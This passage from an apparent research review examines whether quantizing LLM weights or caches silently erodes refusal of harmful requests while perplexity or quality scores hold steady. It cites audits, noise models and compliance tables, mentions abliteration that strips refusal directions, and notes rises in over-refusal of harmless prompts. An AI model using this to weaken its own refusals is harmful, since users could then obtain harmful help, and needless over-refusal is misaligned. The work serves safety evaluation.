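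The kind of token may matter more than its position. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) measured the divergence between 16-bit models and their 3-bit AWQ builds on mathematics problems. Divergence was highest at words that mark hesitation or a branch in the reasoning, and lowest at tokens that carry out calculations. The start of a reply to a borderline request is also a branching point, so it may diverge more than average while hundreds of more predictable tokens keep the mean low. However, extending this result from mathematics to refusal is a guess.

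Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) ran a more direct test in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They kept the weights at 16 bits and quantized the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for use in generating each new one. For each harmful prompt that a model refused with a 16-bit cache but answered with a 4-bit cache, they found the first token at which the two replies differed.

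| Model | Refusals that became answers | Differ at token 1 | First differ at tokens 2–10 | First differ later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 465 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 8% | 74% | 18% |

The Qwen result fits the first-token account perfectly, but quantizing the cache had also ruined that model's perplexity, and a broken model might start every reply differently. Mistral is the better test because its perplexity had risen by only 3%. Its first token changed in only four of 50 cases, although 41 of the replies had diverged by the tenth token. That fits an account in which the first few tokens matter, but it is weak evidence, because a model that changed one token in eight at random throughout the reply would first diverge at about the eighth token on average, close to the measured average of 7.6.

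Newer training methods may spread refusal over more of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as concentrated in the first few tokens, citing Qi and colleagues. But *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety before it replies, reports a high divergence from the base model throughout the reply on safety prompts. The method in *ShallowDefend* has the model assess the request first, and the divergence between the versions with and without safety training then peaks around the token that states the decision. Averaging would hide a change at that later token as easily as one at the start. Quantization can also affect the reply after its opening words. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found a shift in a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build even when the tester had fixed the first tokens of the reply.

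### Some refusals are close calls

The 200-token example also depends on the original model's choice being close. If the original had given the refusal a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.6, moving the same 0.2 would have left it at 0.79, and the model would still have refused. Whether the refusal changes depends on the size of the original margin relative to the shift in probability.

A simple noise model makes this precise. Let $m$ be the lead that refusing has over answering, measured in logits, and suppose that quantization adds a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The refusal flips when the error is negative and larger than the lead, which happens with probability

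$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between the values to which a weight can round, so it also doubles $\sigma$.

| Margin at the starting precision | Chance of a flip | With one bit fewer | With two bits fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6σ | under 0.001% | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 6.7% | 23% |
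| 1σ | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 40% | 45% |

Refusals with wide margins hold for several quantization steps and then fail quickly, while those with narrow margins are unreliable from the start. Under the same noise model, the usual metrics might give little warning of these failures. The rise in KL divergence from the Q6_K to the Q4_K_M build of Llama 3 8B suggests that $\sigma$ grows about 2.4-fold. If the noise on refusals grows in proportion, a refusal with a 5% chance of flipping at Q6_K has about a 25% chance at Q4_K_M. Perplexity rises by 2.5% over the same step.

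Margins also determine which way the refusal rate moves. In the earlier example, the original model refuses 450 of 500 harmful prompts. If the refusals have margins of 3σ and the answers have margins of 0.5σ, noise will on average remove fewer than one refusal and add 15, raising the refusal rate from 90% to 93%. If the margins are swapped, noise will on average remove 139 refusals and add almost none, lowering the rate to 62%. The quantized build's divergence on encyclopaedia text could be the same in both cases.

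Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, uses this model to explain why quantization might preserve some safe behaviours but not others. Developers train models directly to refuse blunt requests for harm, which should give those refusals wide margins. They don't directly train models to avoid volunteering stereotypes in open-ended answers, so that behaviour should have a narrow margin. Ferrara says quantizers don't account for this difference because they use coding and chat data to determine which weights get more precision.

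The noise model also predicts that safety will hold in some cases, and these may include tests that use directly harmful requests. Ferrara's refusal results fit this prediction. Ferrara tested builds of Qwen3.6-27B at between 5.2 and 1.1 bits per weight, and at every level they refused 98% of directly harmful requests. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about social bias stayed near 97%.

The results for open-ended bias are less clear. On prompts in eight languages that gave the model a chance to volunteer a stereotype, a small Qwen judge classed 4.2% of the 4-bit build's answers as stereotyped, rising to 7.8% for the one-bit build. An independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same series nearly flat, at 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6%, so Ferrara calls the increase provisional. On a second set of prompts, the share rose between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds under both judges, from 13.5% to 23.0%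 in Claude's ratings.

Ferrara calls the explanation "mechanistic, not a proof", and did not measure the margins. Their widths are inferred from the same results they are supposed to explain. They would also have to be very wide. Going from 5.2 to 2.8 bits should make $\sigma$ about five times as large. A refusal would then need a margin of about 13 times the 5.2-bit $\sigma$ to have less than a 1% chance of flipping. A margin that wide is possible for a blunt request, but less likely for one that disguises its purpose.

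The noise model also can't produce the largest recorded losses. A symmetric error gives a refusal at most a 50% chance of flipping, however strong the noise, but Xu and colleagues saw more than 90% of refusals disappear in some heavily quantized caches. Something must have pushed many prompts in the same direction. This is easy to imagine for weights, because a quantizer rounds them once and the same errors then affect every prompt. If those errors lower refusal's lead by 2σ on every harmful prompt, a refusal with a 3σ margin has a 16% chance of flipping instead of 0.13%. This shared push would resemble the one that reversed nearly every answer the 4-bit Gemma 2B build gave to yes-or-no questions.

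### The refusal signal may be weak

Xu and colleagues propose a reason why refusal might be especially vulnerable to quantization. Each layer of a model represents every token as a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, called activations. Earlier research found that moving the activations along a small number of directions makes a model refuse or stop refusing. If the signal along those directions is weak, a rounding error that is tiny relative to the whole vector could obscure it.

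Their derivation starts from an activation vector $h$ with $d$ dimensions, of which refusal uses a subspace of $r$ dimensions. Write $\Pi h$ for the part of $h$ that lies in that subspace. The squared length of a vector is its energy, and the energy-concentration ratio compares the energy per dimension in the refusal subspace with the average over the whole space:

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert\Pi h\rVert^2/r}{\lVert h\rVert^2/d}$$

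Now suppose that quantization adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Here $\sigma$ is the noise on an activation, before it reaches the logits. The whole vector then picks up noise energy of $d\sigma^2$ and the refusal subspace picks up $r\sigma^2$. Dividing signal by noise in each case gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}}=\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{d\sigma^2},\qquad
\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}}=\frac{\lVert\Pi h\rVert^2}{r\sigma^2}=\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}}$$

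The signal-to-noise ratio for refusal is thus lower by a factor of $1/\alpha$. For example, if the average direction has an energy of 1 and the refusal direction has an energy of 0.01, then $\alpha$ is 0.01. Noise with a variance of 0.01 is 1% of the signal over the whole vector, but it equals the signal along the refusal direction.

The noise is no stronger along the refusal direction than elsewhere, so the argument holds only if the refusal signal is weak. It isn't enough for refusal to use few directions. If those directions carry an average amount of energy per dimension, $\alpha$ is 1 and refusal is no more exposed than anything else, and if they carry more, refusal is less exposed.

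Xu and colleagues reason that values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the gap they see between perplexity and refusal, but they assume these values rather than measure them. The closest measurement is of quantization error along the refusal direction, which was 8.2 times as large in Qwen 2.5 7B as in Mistral 7B. But Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times as large, and the size of the error doesn't show how strong the signal is.

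The argument also assumes equal noise in every direction, but real rounding errors depend on how the quantizer sets its scales. It treats perplexity as if it followed the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole vector, although predicting a particular word may also depend on a few directions with weak signals. Even when the ratio is low, whether a refusal flips still depends on the margin, meaning how far the activations of a refused prompt lie from those of a prompt the model would answer.

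The same experiments give firmer evidence for a related mechanism. A few positions in the activation vector, called outlier channels, take much larger values than the rest. If a quantizer uses one scale for all channels, the outliers make the steps between values wide. With steps of size 1, for example, a channel whose values vary between −0.4 and 0.4 rounds entirely to zero, and its information is lost. Xu and colleagues quantized the cache of Qwen's first layer to 3 bits with a single scale, leaving the other layers at 16 bits, and the model lost 427 of its 515 refusals. It lost 110 when each channel had its own scale, and none when they quantized a random 5% of the channels.

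The loss depends on how the error is distributed across channels, as the geometric account requires. The experiment doesn't establish that refusal has low energy, and it concerns the cache rather than the weights. Common weight formats such as Q4_0 already give each small block of weights its own scale, which limits the error an outlier can cause.

### Rounding may damage weak features first

Studies of other abilities offer some evidence on whether rounding does more harm to weak signals. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, examined Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Duan ran the original and rounded versions over the same 500,000 tokens and measured the correlation between each feature's activity in the two. A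 feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

| Precision | Perplexity change | Features surviving | Blurred (0.5–0.9) | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.65% although nearly a fifth of the features had become blurred. Anyone using perplexity alone would have preferred this version to the 8-bit one and even to the original. The up-and-down pattern is another reason to be wary of perplexity, since Duan used very simple rounding and the improvement is more likely an accident of the errors than a real gain. KL divergence might well have reflected the change, so the result is mainly evidence against perplexity.

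Quantization damaged weak features most. Duan sorted the features by the highest activation each reached in the original model. At 6 bits, 92% of the strongest quarter survived, compared with 5% of the weakest quarter. Removing the smallest weights instead, which raised perplexity by a similar amount, harmed largely the same features, so their fragility seems to come more from the model than from the compression method. This supports the general idea behind $\alpha$, that rounding damages weak signals first.

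These results don't show that refusal suffers, because Duan didn't test safety or check whether any of the blurred features contribute to refusal. A feature with a correlation of 0.85 may still work well enough, and an earlier study of pruned models found that whether a feature survived pruning didn't necessarily predict how much it mattered to the output.

Quantization can damage some of what a model writes much more than the rest. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked models to use 429 rare English words in sentences and to define them. The 2-bit build of Granite 4.0 H 1B, a small IBM model, still used nearly all the words it had used before, but it gave 43.6% fewer correct definitions. It also wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", though a dirge is a mournful song. On 100 common words, it gave only 12% fewer correct definitions, which was not a statistically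 significant change.

The 2-bit build of Qwen2.5 7B had almost the same perplexity penalty and a very different outcome.

| 2-bit build | Perplexity increase | Loss of correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H 1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |

These are different models, and one has about seven times as many parameters, so the pair can't show that two builds of the same model with equal perplexity would lose different amounts. Across all nine builds that Singh and colleagues compared, perplexity ranked the losses very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96, but a given increase in perplexity didn't correspond to any particular loss of definitions. The damage was also noticeable, since a 45% increase in perplexity would worry most publishers. At Q4_K_M, the format many people download, no model with a billion parameters or more had a significant loss.

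Refusals, like rare words, make up a tiny part of the text a model learns from and contribute almost nothing to average perplexity. But a model may see a rare word only a few times, whereas developers deliberately train it to refuse, using many examples. For requests similar to those examples, refusal may be one of the more robust behaviors a model learns. Models get less of this training on requests that are worded unusually, written in less common languages, or close to the limit of what developers prohibit. A weak signal and a narrow margin are more likely to occur together for these requests.

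## Has refusal fallen while perplexity or quality scores held steady?

Any of these mechanisms could make a model refuse less without a visible change in its perplexity. To find out whether this happens, researchers have run safety tests and recorded a quality metric on models before and after quantization. The most worrying result would be a model that refuses less while its metric holds steady, because a publisher who checks only the metric would miss the change. The other failures are less serious. If both get worse, the publisher can see from the metric that something is wrong, and if only the metric gets worse, the publisher discards a usable file.

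The audits contain examples of all four outcomes, but the worrying one is rarer and harder to establish than some of their abstracts suggest.

### Early audits

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first audits to question perplexity. It tested compressed versions of Llama 2 and Tülu 2 (Llama 2 trained to follow instructions) for perplexity, toxicity and social bias, but not refusal. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits left all three measures largely unchanged, so perplexity and the safety scores agreed.

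When the researchers pruned the models instead, perplexity rose sharply at high pruning rates while toxicity scores fell, almost to zero with the crudest method. The scores fell because the models had stopped producing real sentences and toxicity classifiers often rate gibberish as harmless, not because the models had become safer.

Hong and colleagues also audited compressed models in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), they found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

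### Perplexity and refusal with a quantized cache

The fullest comparison of perplexity with refusal comes from Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou. They quantized the key-value cache rather than the weights, so their results may not carry over to the quantized models people download. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, most of them blunt. They used the WildGuard classifier to label each reply as refusing or complying, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

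The table shows some of their results. The last column is their main safety measure, the share of the original model's refusals that became answers.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity | Refusal rate | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 7.73 → 7.85 | 99.0% → 98.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, 3 bits | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
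| Gemma 2 9B, 3 bits | 7.73 → 11.72 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 6.86 → 62.12 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4 bits | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

Mild quantization usually changed refusal rates and perplexity little. At 8 bits, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 0.6 points, and only Qwen 2.5 7B's perplexity rose by more than 1%. At every precision, models whose perplexity rose by less than 20% lost at most about five points of refusal rate on either AdvBench or HarmBench, a second list of harmful requests.

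Mistral 7B with a 4-bit cache is the paper's leading example of a silent failure. Its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's, yet it lost 15.2% of its refusals. The original refused 328 of the 520 requests. With the 4-bit cache, 50 of those refusals became answers, but 44 answers became refusals, which left 322. The refusal rate therefore fell by only 1.2 points, although 18% of the responses switched. Xu and colleagues' measure counts only the 50 lost refusals. When they used KIVI, a more careful way of quantizing the cache, the same model lost 31 refusals and gained 30.

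Whether this is a failure depends on what the person quantizing the model wants to preserve. The model's overall rate of helping with harmful requests barely changed, but nearly one request in five had a different outcome, so earlier checks of how the original handled particular requests are no longer reliable.

KL divergence might not have given a warning either. Mistral's perplexity rose almost exactly as much as that of the Q4_K_M build of Llama 3 8B. If Mistral's KL divergence was also similar, it would have looked normal for a 4-bit build.

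The pattern of churn fits the idea that narrow margins matter. Mistral 7B and its larger relative Mixtral 8x7B refused the fewest requests before quantization, 63% and 73%. They also had the most churn at 4 bits, excluding Qwen 2.5 7B, which had broken down. Mixtral lost 40 refusals and gained 40. A model that refuses only two-thirds of a list of blunt requests is probably close to the line between refusing and complying on many of them.

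### Failures that perplexity did catch

In Xu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek 7B's perplexity rose ninefold at 3 bits, so anyone checking perplexity would have rejected the model. They nevertheless present it as another failure with nearly flat perplexity. They also write that Qwen 2.5 7B's perplexity at 6 bits was 1,803 times the original's, but 1,803.2 appears to be the perplexity itself, about 277 times the original's 6.52.

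Qwen's output at 4 bits was badly broken, so its refusal figures may not mean much. It refused only 10% of the AdvBench requests, yet WildGuard classed 97% of its replies to harmless prompts as refusals. A classifier trained on ordinary replies may label text this broken almost arbitrarily.

Yi 1.5 9B at 3 bits is a less extreme case. Its perplexity rose by 26% and its refusal rate fell by 17 points. Perplexity didn't hold steady, but the model still writes well. Mistral 7B's perplexity rose more at 3 bits, by 35%, but its refusal rate went up by 0.4 points.

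### Refusals that outlasted good perplexity

Using perplexity as a safety test can also lead a publisher to overestimate the loss of refusals. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B had nearly five times its original perplexity, but it lost only eight of its 484 refusals and gained 25.

However, the model's refusal rate also rose from 7.6% to 30.4% on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which are worded to look dangerous. It was refusing more requests of every kind, which a test made up only of harmful requests would rate as an improvement. Weight quantization can raise or lower this kind of over-refusal. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes between −15.2 and +22.4 points for small models at 4 bits.

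Gemma 2 9B is the cleaner example. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose by 52%, but its refusal rate fell by less than a percentage point, and it refused 20.0% of harmless prompts, up from 16.4%. The rise in perplexity wrongly suggested a large loss of refusal, although the model had presumably become worse at other things.

Across the eleven models at 3 bits, the rise in perplexity and the share of refusals lost have a Spearman correlation of about 0.55. Without the three models whose perplexity rose most, the correlation is about −0.2. The remaining eight models are too few to establish that there is no relationship, but the pattern resembles what Nikolić and colleagues found for benchmark scores, where most of the correlation came from the broken models.

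### Nine hidden failures in a 51-row audit

Other audits compare refusal with scores for the quality of a model's replies. Kadadekar (2026) makes the strongest claim about such scores in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from four families, none larger than about seven billion parameters. Six of the combinations are baselines, 34 are GGUF builds from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, and eleven are 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ.

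Kadadekar gave each model 735 prompts to measure quality and 468 to measure safety. The quality tests produced three main scores:

- BERTScore compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, using another model's internal representations.
- ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order.
- A coherence score uses numerical representations of whole sentences.

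Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points while quality falls by no more than 2. If quality falls by up to 5 points, the build is a near-hidden danger. Nine builds were hidden dangers and one was a near-hidden danger.

| Model | Format | BERTScore change (points) | Refusal change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
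| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

These are net losses, unlike the 15.2% for Mistral's cache. All of them are multiples of 1/220, so the refusal rate was apparently measured on 220 prompts. Even the smallest loss in the table would then mean 25 fewer refusals, too many for a few borderline replies to explain.

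Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list. Two more, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and refusals. Only three of the 34 GGUF builds are on the list, all at Q3_K_S or Q2_K. Refusal rates, as labelled by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 points in the GGUF builds from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds and advises against treating any format as safe by default.

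### Would perplexity or KL divergence have missed them?

The audit didn't measure perplexity or KL divergence. BERTScore and ROUGE-L compare a reply with a reference answer, so they don't show how far a build has moved from the original model. The results are evidence that a publisher can't infer refusal from these quality scores, but they don't show whether a measure of distance from the original model would have flagged the same builds.

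A quality check might well have flagged the worst hidden dangers, because an 8-point rise in BERTScore is itself a large change. The paper's text describes quality staying "within 2 percentage points of baseline", but the rule as plotted has no upper limit, so any rise counts as retained quality. If the limit applied in both directions, four of the nine hidden dangers would no longer qualify: the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 1B, the GPTQ build of Phi-2 and the Q2_K build of Qwen2.5 7B. The other five lost between 12 and 23 points of refusal rate, compared with 12 to 68 for the full list.

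The rise in Llama 3.2 1B's scores probably wasn't an improvement. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which has the same sample counts and so seems to come from the same project, reports that ROUGE-L also rose by about 26 and 27 points for the two builds. It attributes the gains to degenerate, more repetitive output. A model that has begun to repeat itself has probably moved far from the original, which would raise its KL divergence. This is a guess, because nobody has published the KL divergence for these builds, but it is more likely than none of the failures showing up in any metric.

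The Q2_K builds would probably have failed a perplexity check too, as the Q2_K build of Llama 3 8B would.

That leaves the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B as the best evidence. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points while their BERTScores moved by less than 1.5 points.

### Judges and software

The refusal losses in the table seem to come from a program that searches for refusal phrases, which makes errors of its own. Kadadekar therefore also had Google's Gemma 3 12B label the replies, and then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of the safety items. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of items overall and 91.1% of those from AdvBench. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category under the second judge.

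One of them is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. By the first judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed its refusal rate by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 13.6 points in the table, would fall below the 10-point threshold. The large failures don't depend on the method in this way. By the same labels, refusal changed by as much as 57 points among the AWQ builds and 51 among the GPTQ builds.

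The software is a bigger concern. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, and made the AWQ and GPTQ builds with separate libraries. Programs can format the same request differently before passing it to a chat model, which can affect whether the model refuses. The software clearly differs for the two 7-billion-parameter models. Their baseline is a Q8_0 GGUF build, according to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), so an AWQ build of Mistral 7B differs from it in both rounding and software.

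Seven of the nine hidden dangers are AWQ or GPTQ builds, so a software difference, rather than rounding, could explain some of the lost refusals and perhaps the odd rises in BERTScore. The practical warning still holds, because a publisher who changed format and software together would still have seen steady quality scores and far fewer refusals.

### Correlations that change sign

Kadadekar's other main result is that quality and safety have no consistent relationship across models. The audit takes 36 pairs of one quality measure and one safety measure and calculates each pair's correlation within each model. Every pair correlates positively in at least one model and negatively in at least one other. BERTScore and refusal, for example, correlate positively in three models and negatively in three others.

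This sounds decisive, but chance alone would produce nearly the same result. Suppose there is no true correlation, so that each of the six models is equally likely to show a positive or a negative sign. The chance that all six agree is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^6=\tfrac1{32}\approx3\%$$

The signs would therefore split 97% of the time. If the 36 pairings were independent, we would expect about 35 splits from noise alone. They aren't independent, because they all use the same builds, so a split in all 36 is even less surprising.

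The splits are evidence against a strong and uniform link between these quality scores and safety. If every model had a 90% chance of showing a positive correlation, only about 47% of pairings would split. But the splits don't establish that quality predicts better safety in some model families and worse safety in others, because each correlation covers at most nine formats of one model, and hardly anything changed in several of those formats.

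Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations have little statistical power and describes the sign test as a directional screen. The paper reasonably bases its argument on the hidden failures, since a single build that keeps its quality score but loses a fifth of its refusals is enough to refute the rule that steady quality guarantees steady refusal. But such a counterexample doesn't show how often the rule fails, and an audit of six small models can't estimate that for models in general.

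### The choice of quality score

A drop in safety may be hidden or obvious depending on which quality score a publisher checks. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared three builds of Qwen3 4B with the 16-bit original. They gave each model 300 prompts per test and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge the replies. Two tests measured usefulness. InFoBench has explicit instructions, and WildChat has real user requests, many of them vague. The other two tests measured how often the model complied with harmful or deceptive requests.

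| Version | InFoBench followed | WildChat success | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 66.0% | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| INT8 | 80.3% | 62.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| INT4 | 82.3% | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% |

The INT4 build followed one percentage point fewer instructions than the original on InFoBench, but it fulfilled 11 points more of the deceptive requests. A publisher who checked only InFoBench would have seen little sign of a problem, but the build lost 8.3 points on WildChat and 4.4 on MMLU, and either drop would have given some warning.

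InFoBench scores are also a poor guide to which builds are safer. The AWQ build had the lowest score and fulfilled the fewest harmful requests, while the INT4 build had the highest score of the three and fulfilled the most. Harmful compliance at INT4 rose by only 13 prompts out of 300, which could be chance. Deception rose by 33 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues did not report perplexity, so their results don't show whether it would have followed InFoBench or WildChat more closely.

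Their smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lost both quality and safety at INT4. It fulfilled 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Multiple-choice scores changed much less. Accuracy on social bias questions fell by 2.6 points and a truthfulness score rose by 3. The researchers also classed 42% of the INT4 model's replies to harmful requests as incoherent because they were so repetitive. Given the 77.6% compliance rate, at least about a fifth of all replies must have been counted as both incoherent and compliant, so some of the apparent loss of safety is incoherent text.

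Multiple-choice tests can miss a loss of refusal simply because they never require the model to refuse. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested quantized models and, as a control, an unquantized Llama 3.1 8B that had been "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the directions in its activations that produce refusal. The abliterated model gave safe replies to 63.3% of 1,067 open-ended safety questions, compared with 93.1% for the original. Both models scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

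Kharinaev and colleagues' builds produced a mixture of outcomes. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Build | SafetyBench accuracy | Safe replies to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| QUIK, 4 bits | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | −10.6 | −8.6 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | −14.1 | −4.0 |

QUIK kept both knowledge about safety and safe behaviour, QuIP# lost both, and AQLM lost far more of the knowledge than the behaviour. The ranking of the methods varied by model. For Mistral 7B, QUIK was the worst 4-bit method, with 8.4 points fewer safe replies, and AWQ was the best. In an expanded version of the study covering 66 builds, no method was safest across all models, precisions and benchmarks.

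### Audits that found little change

An audit in which refusals hold helps show how common hidden failures are, even though it can't reveal one. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make a model's word choices more random). Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies.

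In seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, the weakest model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature affected the stability of individual decisions much more than quantization did, even where the average attack success rate changed modestly.

Kadadekar's audit and Prasad and Pal's both include 4-bit AWQ builds, but Kadadekar rejected four out of five, while Prasad and Pal found most of theirs as safe as the originals. Kadadekar's models were generally small and included some older ones, and the prompts differed, which might explain the conflicting results. A problem with software or with particular AWQ files could also explain them. AWQ in general seems unlikely to remove refusals on the scale of Kadadekar's worst cases. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized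 LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ and GPTQ changed the share of safe replies to harmful English prompts only slightly, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others.

If most 4-bit builds keep their refusals, a publisher who checks only perplexity will usually release a build that refuses about as much as the original. This would be true even if perplexity had no predictive value. To show that perplexity predicts whether a build keeps its refusals, someone would have to show that the exceptions, such as SmolLM3, have noticeably worse perplexity than the other builds.

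### The missing test of KL divergence

As of late 2026, no published study seems to correlate KL divergence with lost refusals across a large set of weight-quantized builds. The closest studies each cover half of the comparison. Qamar and colleagues measured divergence and changed answers in 120 configurations, but on question-answering tests. Xu and colleagues measured refusal in detail, but compared it with perplexity and quantized only the cache.

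*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* comes closest to giving people who quantize models a usable rule. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to six models and measured KL divergence together with accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and retrieval. All six kept their original accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that threshold, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the divergence. The researchers didn't test refusal, so the threshold may not apply to it.

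Measuring the KL divergence of Kadadekar's 34 GGUF builds from their 16-bit originals could fill much of this gap with little extra work, since the builds already have refusal results and llama.cpp can measure the divergence. The builds from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M would be the informative ones, but their refusal rates moved by less than three points, so 220 prompts per build would probably be too few to tell a small real loss from chance.

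## Do builds that lose the same likelihood change refusal in the same way?

An audit of published builds can't easily show why one of them refuses less, because the builds differ in format, software, calibration text and how far they have moved from the original model. A cleaner test changes a model's weights by the same amount in several ways and compares likelihood and refusal for each version. Ege Kaya did this in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, published in November 2026. Among versions that had lost nearly the same amount of likelihood, some answered harmful requests more often than the original model and others less often.

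### Three models in two settings

Kaya tested the small chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main build of each came from mlx-lm, a program for running and quantizing models on Apple computers. By default, it rounds weights to 4 bits in groups of 64. Other builds used 8 bits, smaller groups, a mixture of 4 and 6 bits, or MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

Kaya generated replies to 200 harmless prompts with each original model, then calculated how much less probable those replies were under each build. The likelihood loss is the average increase in negative log-likelihood per token. For example, a loss of 0.144 nats multiplies perplexity on those replies by $e^{0.144}$, an increase of about 15%.

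Kaya measured compliance in two settings. In the forced start, a model received one of 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and a judge model labelled whether it went on to produce harmful content. This tests whether the model still refuses after its reply has begun to comply, and Kaya expected any damage to refusal to be easiest to detect there. In the free start, the model wrote its whole reply to one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get a model to answer it.

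Each build answered the same prompts as its original, and the statistical test uses only the prompts whose label changed. If quantization had no net effect, labels would be equally likely to change in either direction.

Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private code repository, not a public registry. Results on 200 development prompts guided the free-start tests. On those prompts, Llama's 4-bit build complied 14.5 points less than the original, and Qwen3's complied 10.0 points more. On 400 fresh prompts the shifts were −10.3 and +3.8, and only Llama's was significant after correction for multiple tests. The fresh prompts matter because the largest of several early results usually shrinks somewhat when retested.

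### Likelihood loss beside the shift in compliance

These are the results for the default 4-bit builds. A positive shift means more compliance with harmful requests.

| Model | Likelihood loss (nats per token) | Shift, forced start (points) | Shift, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.038 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.138 | −1.6 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.144 | +6.2 | −2.3 |

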